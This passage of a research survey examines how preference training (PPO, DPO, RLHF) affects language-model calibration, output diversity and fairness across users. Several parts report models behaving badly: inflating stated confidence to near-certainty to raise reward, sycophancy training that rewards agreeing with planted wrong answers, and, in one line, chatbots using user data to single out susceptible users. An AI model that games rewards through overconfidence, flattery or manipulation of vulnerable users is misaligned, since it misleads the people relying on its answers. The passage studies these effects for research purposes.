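| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| Confidence prompts, retrained reward model (PPO-M) | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| Confidence prompts, adjusted reward (PPO-C) | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

The paper's summary says that ordinary PPO worsened calibration. When Llama answered directly, however, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell on four of the six tests, mostly because accuracy rose. Mistral-7B's ECE rose on five of six, by less than 0.02 each time. Stated confidence probably rose too. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For Llama, that sum was 92.6 per cent before PPO and 93.7 per cent after.

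The run with confidence prompts is better evidence against the reward model, because in that run the reward model scored the stated confidence itself. The same sum gives an average confidence of 99.7 per cent. AUROC fell to almost 0.5, so the model stated near-total confidence whether or not its answer was right.

Leng and colleagues offer two remedies. PPO-M gives the reward model further training on the altered pairs, so that it prefers high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score before the answer is scored, then computes

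adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where r̄ is a running average of past rewards and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores above average earns more if the model was confident, and one that scores below average earns less.

Both remedies lowered ECE, but neither raised AUROC above its level before PPO on this test, so most of the gain came from lower confidence overall. PPO-C's reward is linear in the confidence s. If an answer scores one point above average, a confidence of 0.7 adds 0.4 to the reward and a confidence of 1 adds a full point. A model that optimised this reward perfectly would therefore always state a confidence of 0 or 1. Both methods also treat a high reward as a sign that an answer is right. Where raters preferred a wrong answer, PPO-M trains the reward model to score that answer higher when it is stated with high confidence.

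### A null result on sycophancy

If training a model to agree with users damages its calibration, this might show in its answer probabilities. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, looked for this damage in Qwen3-8B. The reward was artificial and involved no human raters. The model received +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, with up to 0.5 more for language that expressed certainty.

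After 750 training steps, expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 MMLU questions had risen from 0.097 to 0.103. The study found no statistically significant effect (p = 0.38), so its title claims more than its data show. Sahoo also corrected the finished models' probabilities, using 200 of the questions to fit the correction. On the other 800, the sycophantic model's ECE fell to 0.042, lower than the untouched model's 0.060 after the same correction.

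The experiment leaves open the possibility that sycophantic rewards harm calibration. Its 95 per cent intervals for expected calibration error were about 0.05 wide, so it could easily have missed a moderate change. It also measured only the probabilities of the letters A to D, while part of the reward acted on the model's choice of words.

### When rescaling is enough

Rescaling corrects a model's confidence without retraining it. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the model's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With two possible answers, this divides the log-odds by the same constant. The table shows two corrections to the earlier reward, which gave every favourite answer a one-unit bonus at β = 2. The temperature of 3.36 corrects the model's confidence on the 70 per cent questions.

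| Base confidence and accuracy | Confidence after training | After temperature scaling | After subtracting 2 from the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.7% | 67% | 60% |
| 70% | 94.5% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 78% | 90% |

Subtracting 2 works perfectly because training added exactly 2 to the log-odds on every question. Temperature scaling would have worked perfectly if the reward gap had been proportional to the base policy's log-odds. In either case, training changes the model's confidence but not the order of questions ranked by confidence, and a developer with some labelled questions can undo the change.

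A correction that uses only the final confidence cannot undo the loss if training gives different questions the same confidence. Suppose the bonus is 1.4 units on the 60 per cent questions and 0.5 units on the 90 per cent ones. At β = 2, the model ends up about 96 per cent confident on both. The correction must then assign both the same value, and if they are equally common, the best value is 75 per cent. This returns ECE to 0, but AUROC has dropped from 0.70 to 0.50. Rescaling that preserves the order of the confidences never changes AUROC, so it could not have fixed the Llama model that reported near-certainty on almost everything. The lost distinction may survive elsewhere in such a model, for example in its answer probabilities.

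Very high probabilities can also become indistinguishable from one another. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7 per cent of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7 per cent. No formula applied to those numbers can rank the questions within either group, because they all have the same confidence. Yet after recalibration, GPT-4o's expected calibration error was at most 0.048 on every benchmark in the paper.

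### Repair by further training

Further training can add information that rescaling cannot. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) chose four open models that were badly calibrated after RLHF or DPO. They attribute the poor calibration to the models learning from preference pairs to put nearly all the probability on one response, then doing the same with multiple-choice options. To correct this, they fine-tuned the models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers.

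On new questions from the same exams, the repair reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.06–0.11. On a different exam, the repair's advantage was less consistent, and temperature scaling did at least as well for two of the four models. The repair did not clearly harm general answers. GPT-4 preferred the repaired models to the originals in 46 to 62 per cent of comparisons.

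A version that also trained on the text of the questions raised accuracy much further but had a higher expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.05 to 0.10. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a theoretical accuracy threshold, above which a model can't be perfectly calibrated. The threshold applies to the probabilities the network itself produces, so a developer could still keep the network's answers and replace its confidence in them with their measured accuracy.

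Xie and colleagues compared training methods on Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Each method used the same data from seven tasks, labeled with correct answers rather than human preferences. For tasks with open-ended answers, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes" as its confidence.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
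|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

ECE improved under both GRPO and DPO, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although the paper's abstract says that both methods made confidence less reliable. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning damages confidence. It does provide good evidence that supervised fine-tuning repairs confidence on tasks like those it trains on.

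The repair made the model's confidence more useful. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents for a trivia question whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Before the repair, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25 to 31 per cent, because nearly all its confidences were close to 0 or 1. After the repair, the same change increased the share from 2 to 84 per cent. At a threshold of 0.7, the repaired model looked up 58 per cent of the questions and got 95 per cent of the accuracy gain it would have got from looking up all of them.

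### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers could design the reward so that a model never gains by overstating its confidence. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense relay an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. If a wrong answer lost three points and a right one earned one, guessing would raise the score on average only when the model's chance of being right was above 75 per cent.

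A proper scoring rule goes further and makes the true probability the best number to report. The Brier score is the standard example. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let c be the stated confidence, and let the reward be −(c − y)². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

−(c − p)² − p(1 − p)

With a quadratic (Brier) reward, a model's average score is highest when its stated confidence, c, equals its probability of being correct, p. When p is 0.7, stating 0.7 scores −0.21 on average and claiming certainty scores −0.30. Stronger optimisation therefore moves stated confidence towards p, whereas PPO-C's reward, which is linear in confidence, moves it towards the extremes.

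If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can earn the maximum of 0 by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Adding one point for a right answer removes this incentive. If the model reports its true chance p of being right, its expected reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance. Its answer probabilities would still sharpen, so users would have to rely on the stated confidence.

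This works only if y records whether the answer was right, which limits it to questions someone can check. If y recorded a rater's approval, the model would learn to state the chance that the rater approves. Among wrong answers, it would then be most confident in the ones raters find most convincing.

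## Does human feedback make outputs less varied?

Training that pushes probability towards the highest-scoring answer damages calibration and can also make a model repeat itself. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city. This is mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few responses where many would be acceptable. Repetition is harmless when someone asks for the capital of Chile, but not when a novelist wants ten different plots or a researcher wants a model to imitate a varied population.

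### A mistaken attribution

The term became popular among language model researchers through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture. It compared GPT-3 before post-training with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that many people believed had been trained with RLHF. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that the question had no single answer. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the pretrained model spread its choices fairly evenly. The post's original title named RLHF as the cause.

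That was wrong. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explained that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model, and a comment below it gave details OpenAI had since published. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The training therefore used human feedback to choose examples, but it didn't involve a reward model. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the rated outputs came from a mix of earlier trained models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, fine-tuning on their outputs could have reproduced their tendencies.

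A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, some of which had more varied outputs than their base models. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning and RLHF more systematically. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), the 2023 study found that on summarisation, RLHF with PPO made answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. On instruction-following, it found no meaningful difference in variety.

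### Raters who prefer the familiar

One explanation for why preference training narrows outputs is that people like text that seems familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) proposed this and called it typicality bias. According to Skobelev and colleagues, the study found that annotators tended to favour the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability, even when both responses were equally correct. More probable text may also be clearer or better organised, so familiarity may not be the only reason annotators preferred it.

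Suppose the learned reward is true utility plus a bonus for familiarity:

r(x,y) = u(x,y) + α·log π0(y|x)

where α measures the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the training formula gives

π(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)·exp(βu + αβ·log π0(y|x)) = π0(y|x)^(1+αβ)·exp(βu)

Equally good answers have the same exp(βu), so that factor cancels, and training raises each answer's base probability to the power 1 + αβ and then rescales. If the base policy gives two such answers 60 and 40 per cent of the time and αβ = 2, their new shares are proportional to 0.6³ = 0.216 and 0.4³ = 0.064, which gives 77 and 23 per cent. With the same αβ, an answer that was ten times as likely as an equally good one becomes a thousand times as likely.

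A slight bias can cause this. With α = 0.1, a response that is ten times as likely as another under the base policy gets a bonus of 0.23, enough for raters to choose it 56 per cent of the time when the two are equally good. At β = 20, αβ = 2. As with length bias, collecting more comparisons would not help.

### How variety changes with optimisation strength

Entropy, H = −Eπ[log π(y|x)], measures how spread out a policy's responses are. exp(H) is the number of equally likely responses that would have the same entropy. For the two answers above, exp(H) falls from 1.96 to 1.71.

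To find how entropy changes as β grows, take the logarithm of the training formula:

log π = log π0 + βr − log Z

An earlier result gave the slope of any average Eπ[g] as the covariance of g and r under the trained policy. Here g is log π, which itself changes with β, at a rate of r − Eπ[r]. That change averages to zero, so it adds nothing to the slope. Therefore

dH/dβ = −Cov(r, log π) = −Cov(r, log π0) − β·Var(r)

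with the covariance and variance both taken under the trained policy. Log Z again drops out.

The covariance with log π0 depends on raters' taste. If they favour responses the base policy already gives often, this term reduces variety from the start of training. If they favour unusual responses, it increases variety for a while. Suppose the base policy gives a common answer 80 per cent of the time and a rare one 20 per cent, and the rare one scores one point higher. Entropy rises until β = 1.39, where the two are equally likely, and then falls. Above β = 2.77, the formerly rare answer has more than 80 per cent of the probability, and the outputs are less varied than before training.

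The variance term can only reduce entropy, even when the reward is exactly right. Suppose the base policy writes two poems equally often, and the reward correctly scores one 0.1 points higher. The better poem's share rises to 73 per cent at β = 10 and to more than 99 per cent at β = 50, though many readers would be happy with either. The reward scores each response separately, so the score cannot depend on how much a response differs from what the model usually writes. Only the KL penalty preserves any of the base policy's spread.

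Some of this loss is desirable. If all good answers score 1 and all bad answers score 0, training removes the bad answers and leaves the good ones in their original proportions. Entropy usually falls, but users lose no good alternatives. Showing that a drop in variety is harmful therefore requires checking which answers became rarer.

### Which stage of training removes the variety?

The entropy formula describes preference training, but models often lose much of their variety before that stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety across the training stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They drew 16 outputs for each prompt on 15 tasks, converted each output into a vector that represents its meaning, and averaged the distances between pairs of vectors. The table shows changes as a percentage of the base model's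 variety.

| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no fine-tuning or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think models learned to reason step by step from about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored some of the lost variety. In both lines, supervised fine-tuning removed more variety than DPO did.

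DPO had a small effect on the Think line partly because little variety was left to remove. It removed about a tenth of the remaining variety, compared with more than a third in the Instruct line. The Instruct preference data also included extra pairs judged by a GPT model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the earlier fine-tuning. As in the sycophancy studies of Olmo 3, the preference pairs came from language models, so the results provide little evidence about human raters.

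The lost variety was mostly in meaning. On story prompts, the final Think model used more varied wording than the base model, but its stories were more alike in meaning, with the distance between them falling from 0.54 to 0.20. An automated judge still preferred its stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the base model's variety on these prompts, but the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

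In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) found that the variety of answers from an earlier model, OLMo-2, fell after supervised fine-tuning, again after DPO, and again after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They measured variety by how well a separate language model could predict one answer after reading others to the same prompt.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) instead asked models to choose at random with stated probabilities, such as A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. It measured the error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the request. Across the same OLMo-2 stages, the error rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 0.41 and 0.44 after the later stages. Making the weight changes from supervised fine-tuning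 a quarter larger raised the error after that stage from 0.32 to 0.41, which is direct evidence that the stage contributes.

The same test shows that a model can lose this ability without RLHF. According to public descriptions, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. Its error was 0.45, compared with 0.20 for the base model. For Llama 3.1, whose training included RLHF, the error rose less, from 0.19 to 0.34.

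### Lost mistakes and lost alternatives

When a base model gives 16 different answers to an arithmetic problem, its outputs are varied mainly because most of them are wrong. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated this kind of variety from variety among correct answers. They measured the average distance between all outputs, then between only the correct ones. For example, if the first figure falls by 0.20 during post-training and the second by 0.12, then 60 per cent of the lost variety was among correct answers, and the rest comes from fewer or less varied mistakes.

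The share of lost variety that came from narrowing among correct answers depended heavily on the task. It was 83 per cent on a test of following precise instructions, 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics, 38 per cent on one programming test and less than 10 per cent on another, HumanEval, where nearly all the lost variety was in wrong programs. The loss can't be divided this way for stories or contested opinions, because they have no answer key, but losing alternatives probably matters most there.

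Losing correct alternatives makes it less useful to draw many answers and take the most common one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model was already right 93 per cent of the time, so it had less room to improve. But its 16 answers were also nearly identical, so they added little independent evidence. On TruthfulQA, taking the most common answer lowered every model's accuracy, because that answer was often the misconception the question was testing.

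### Collapse without human preferences

Reinforcement learning can make a model's outputs less varied even when the reward comes from a program that checks answers rather than from human preferences. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, drawing eight attempts at each and rewarding correct answers, then tested it on two harder sets of problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, the chance that a single attempt was correct barely changed, from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 256 attempts was correct fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

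Under the ideal training formula, this would not happen on the training problems themselves. Every correct solution gets the same reward, so the probability of each grows by the same factor, and the chance of finding one in 256 attempts cannot fall. But real training reinforces only the solutions that appear among the eight attempts. Common solutions are therefore reinforced more often and become even more common, while a rare correct solution may never appear.

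Chen and colleagues argue that most of this training is wasted if the goal is to solve more problems in many attempts. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it within 256 if its true success rate is one in eight. But the true rate may be lower. At 1 per cent, the model has an 8 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts and an 8 per cent chance of failing all 256. An experiment still supports the main point. When the researchers trained the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, it solved more of the difficult benchmark problems within 256 attempts than it had before training.

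They also found that ordinary training enabled the model to solve some new problems, but left it unable to solve a larger number that it could solve before. The total can therefore fall even when the model learns something new. Their method gives more weight to problems where training is likely to extend what the model can solve. On the two harder collections, it did better than the base model at every number of attempts they report, whereas standard methods did worse than the base model when the number of attempts was large.

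### When outputs are too varied

Comparing a model with its base policy shows whether variety has fallen, but not how much variety would be right. Skobelev and colleagues instead compared models with people. They calculated the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divided the model's value by the human value. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers match more often than people's do. If people split 60–40 between two answers, their collision probability is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that splits 77–23 has a collision probability of 0.646, for a ratio of 1.24.

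The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on three large opinion surveys. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. For programming, the researchers measured how similar two solutions were in structure instead of requiring an exact match. Those ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Ratios below 1 mean that some models wrote more varied programs than people did, even after post-training.

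Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. Skobelev and colleagues explain this by proving that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most √KL(p ‖ q), where p is the distribution of human answers and q is the model's. A model that closely matches the human distribution must therefore have about as much variety as the human answers. The bound is useful for short survey answers, but it no longer limits the gap once the divergence reaches 1 nat, as it easily can with long texts.

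This result seems to conflict with the large losses from supervised fine-tuning in Olmo 3, but the training data differed. Fine-tuning moves a model towards the variety in its examples, and survey answers from thousands of people are more varied than reasoning examples from two related models. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that fine-tuning on more ordinary instruction data made stories less varied, which is expected if those data cover a narrower range than the pretraining text. Preference training doesn't aim to match the variety in a set of examples, so even unlimited comparisons would give a reward that concentrates the policy as β grows.

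### Asking for more variety

The simplest way to try to restore variety is to raise the sampling temperature, which evens out the probabilities of possible next tokens, but this rarely works well. Conjecture found that raising text-davinci-002's temperature to 1.4 barely changed its stock answer, while at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. Work by Banayeeanzade and colleagues on 14 newer models explains why. They found that a few acceptable tokens have nearly all the probability and the rest are mixed in with a long tail of unacceptable ones, so raising the temperature makes both more likely. Methods that keep only the top-ranked tokens must either drop many acceptable ones or keep some unacceptable ones.

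The gaps can also be too wide for any practical temperature to correct. Jang and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o would have needed a temperature of about 17 to produce a requested 70–30 split on one task, but the highest available setting was 2. This failure does not rule out typicality bias as a cause. If the bias had simply raised each response's base probability to a power, applying the inverse power to the probabilities of whole responses would reverse it, but temperature acts on one token at a time.

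*Verbalized Sampling* proposed changing the request so that the user asks for several responses with a probability for each, then picks from the list. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this reportedly produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the usual variety in creative writing. It plausibly helps because even a model that always produces its most likely list still offers several different items.

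The improvement may not come from stating probabilities, though. Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking GPT-4o for one random choice at a time, including step-by-step reasoning and warnings about bias, and the average error never fell below 0.43. Asking it to state the probabilities cut the error to 0.03, but so did asking for a list of examples without probabilities.

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that asks for all possible answers. Their coverage score adds up the quality of the distinct answers and divides by the best possible total. The table shows scores after 50 answers on questions with a fixed set of correct answers (such as naming a country in North America) and on open-ended requests (such as telling a joke).

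| Prompt | Fixed answers, Llama 8B | Fixed answers, GPT-4o | Open-ended, Llama 8B | Open-ended, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for all answers | 88.6% | 89.8% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Ask for all answers with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 79.2% | 68.6% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

Adding probabilities helped slightly in one case and hurt in three, and the original verbalized sampling prompt did worse than the plain request in all four. The test covers only two models, neither recent, so newer models might benefit more. Still, it shows that evaluations of verbalized sampling need to compare it with asking for a list as well as with asking the same question repeatedly.

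Asking for a list can also lower the quality of the answers. In a separate test on real users' requests, Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers to each request from a randomly chosen model. Asking for all the answers at once instead of one at a time raised the number of distinct answers from 13.7 to 27.8, but the average quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.7. Quality also declined further down each list. Someone who wants one good story may do better with the ordinary prompt.

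### Changing the model

Springer and colleagues found that asking for several different stories in one conversation made instruction-tuned models' stories more varied, but still less varied than those of their base models. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories with ordinary prompting. Springer and colleagues concluded that the problem had to be fixed in training.

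The method begins during pretraining, when each document comes with a short description of its topic, type and contents. During fine-tuning, the model is given similar descriptions but trains only on the responses that follow, so how it chooses descriptions should stay close to what it learned in pretraining. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes a description and then a story to match. In the best case, the loss of variety was about a sixth of that under ordinary fine-tuning. A model with 2.5 billion parameters recovered about 85 per cent of the gap in story variety. However, the method requires control over pretraining, and the experiments compared it with supervised fine-tuning, not with RLHF or DPO.

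*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes repairing a post-trained model by restoring the pretrained weights in selected layers. With verbalized sampling on open-ended questions, the repaired models gave more varied answers than the ordinary post-trained models in all three families tested, and their answers remained mostly correct. Verbalized sampling alone had therefore not recovered all the variety that the pretrained weights could supply.

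## What is lost when one reward must serve different people and purposes?

Preference training makes some of a model's outputs more common than others, and people disagree about which ones those should be. RLHF pools comparisons from many people and fits one score to each response. The scores therefore work like the result of a vote, and they depend on how the fitting procedure combines the comparisons.

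### How the fitted scores count votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the responses in the set. The result assumes that labels are unlimited and that every pair is compared equally often. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) adds that the reward function must be able to give each response any score.

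The proof is short. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest where its slope with respect to every score is zero, which for response a means

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

The right-hand side is a's Borda count times the number of responses. The left-hand side is the function Σ_b σ(t − r(b)) evaluated at t = r(a). This function is the same for every response and increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

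*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of its 10 head-to-head votes, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so red gets the highest score even though a majority prefers blue to either alternative.

Red is a defensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But it wins only because green is in the comparisons. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. The three blue supporters could also change the result by lying. If they pretended to like red least, red would drop to 4 wins and blue would come first with 6. *Jackpot!* assumes that all five people vote on every pair, which rarely happens in preference datasets. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF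 does follow majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

### A mild majority against a minority with much at stake

Votes record which response people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. It can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, or use the space for other advice. The utilities below are illustrative.

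| Users | Share | Grant information | Other advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 80% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Low-income | 20% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Average utility | | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If everyone chooses the response that is better for them, 80 per cent of the labels favour the other advice. Its score is 1.39 points higher, and strong training makes the model stop giving the grant information. A base policy that gave each response half the time had an average utility of 0.55, so training makes the model worse, even though every label was sincere and correct for the person who gave it.

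More labels would not reveal the problem. If the low-income students valued the grant information at only 0.2, they would make the same choices, but the other advice would have the higher average utility, 0.50 compared with 0.44. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average utility from comparisons like these.

Unsystematic disagreement doesn't cause this damage. They also prove that the scores rank responses by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Personal taste in phrasing might come close to meeting these conditions. The grant example doesn't, because one group cares far more about one particular response.

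### Two purposes in one dataset

The same arithmetic applies when raters judge by different standards. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, but a reward model trained on all of them has no information about which standard applied to which pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect with jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. For each prompt, reward models scored one safe and one harmful response.

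| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the harmful response nearly seven times as often as the harmlessness model did. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response, with a wider range where the standards conflict, and judged responses by the bottom 1 per cent of that range. This reduced the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4 per cent and left helpfulness accuracy at 66.2 per cent. They did not train a chatbot on these cautious scores.

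### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a training method can lose when people disagree:

distortion = best achievable average utility / trained model's average utility

The best policy in the numerator is chosen using everyone's utilities, which lie between 0 and 1, and under the same KL limit as the trained model. In the grant example, the ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations.

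Their model assumes that each person follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, choosing x over y with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))). The constant κ measures how reliably people choose what they value more. (The paper calls it β, which this report uses for optimisation strength.) Unreliable choices are useful because they show how strongly people prefer one option to another. At κ = 1, the higher-income students choose almost at random and the low-income students choose the grant information 71 per cent of the time, so it wins 52 per cent of all votes. Above κ ≈ 5, the higher-income majority follows its mild preference consistently enough to outvote the low-income students.

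Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a share q of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at a small amount ε. Choose q so that the special response wins exactly half its comparisons:

q(σ(κ) − ½) = (1 − q)(σ(κε) − ½)

Every pair now splits evenly, so a dataset with one comparison per person gives no clue to which response is special. For small ε, σ(κε) − ½ is close to κε/4, and the special response's average utility exceeds that of the others by a factor of

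q / ((1 − q)ε) ≈ κ / (4σ(κ) − 2)

The factor is 1.08 at κ = 1, 2.53 at κ = 5 and 5.00 at κ = 10. With many responses to choose from, a method that can only guess loses nearly all of it.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, has distortion no greater than this factor in the limit of unlimited data. It looks for a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half their comparisons against those of any other policy within the KL limit, and it does this without fitting scores. Gölz and colleagues prove only that distortion for RLHF without a KL limit is at most the square of the factor, or 6.4 at κ = 5. Their analysis treats DPO as equivalent to RLHF.

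### When the loss grows exponentially

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. The example below follows the paper's construction, with κ = 10 and one person in 1,000 in the minority.

| Response | Utility to the minority | Utility to everyone else | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.06% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.10% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.999 | – |

C is the best response, but the base policy gives it so rarely that the KL limit rules it out. That leaves A and B, which the base policy gives equally often. A is about 100 times better on average, and people would choose it over B 73 per cent of the time.

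The dataset, however, consists almost entirely of comparisons with C. B's few supporters nearly always choose it over C, while almost everyone finds A much worse than C, so B wins slightly more often than A and scores 0.52 points higher. At β = 10, training raises B's share to 99.4 per cent and cuts average utility from the base policy's 0.050 to 0.0016. Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with κ, because the more consistent the majority is, the smaller the minority that can change which response scores higher. If the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently, distortion has no limit even at a fixed κ.

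*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply that shares an author with the original paper, traces the exponential growth to the source of the comparisons. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues prove that, in a representative range of KL penalties, distortion is roughly proportional to κB, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the preference data and its probability under the base policy. When the two distributions match, distortion is at most proportional to κ, which is the best possible up to a constant. Both results assume that people follow Bradley–Terry models and that training clips extreme rewards.

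The three-response example fits this explanation. If the comparisons came from the base policy, nearly all would compare A with B, A would score 1.0 point higher, and training would favour A. According to the paper's plain-language summary, the loss from a mismatch is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers who collect comparisons of their own model's outputs have a smaller mismatch than those who reuse a public dataset or another group's reward model.

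Matching the data does not fix the grant example, which has only two responses. Strong training still removes the grant information when κ is 10, and the distortion is still 1.2. The reply makes large average losses less likely but does not rule out modest ones, which can fall entirely on one group.

### Good on average, worse for some

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measures distortion separately for each group of users. If half the users value only the first of two responses and half value only the second, any policy that responds to everyone the same way has an average utility of 0.5. A policy that takes the user's group as input can reach 1.

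They tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison. The researchers then used other people's ratings to measure how well the resulting policies served six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 play different people and rate six answers about why the sky is blue. The table shows average distortion for whichever group fared worst.

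| Policy | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Policy that varies by group | 1.08 | 1.07 |

For coffee, training one policy raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-served group did better under the untrained policy. The result was the opposite for the answers about the sky, partly because two of the six were factually wrong. Training on pooled comparisons helps everyone when it removes answers nobody should want, but does more harm to minorities when the choice is a matter of taste.

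Brodkey and colleagues' method requires information about which groups each user belongs to, and the developer must choose those groups in advance. Using information about users also carries a risk, since the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained used it to single out susceptible users.

### When the purpose changes after training

One person can also want different things at different times. Gans shows that training on an accurate reward never lowers welfare, but this guarantee holds only while the objective stays fixed. His Theorem 5 deals with an objective that may change.

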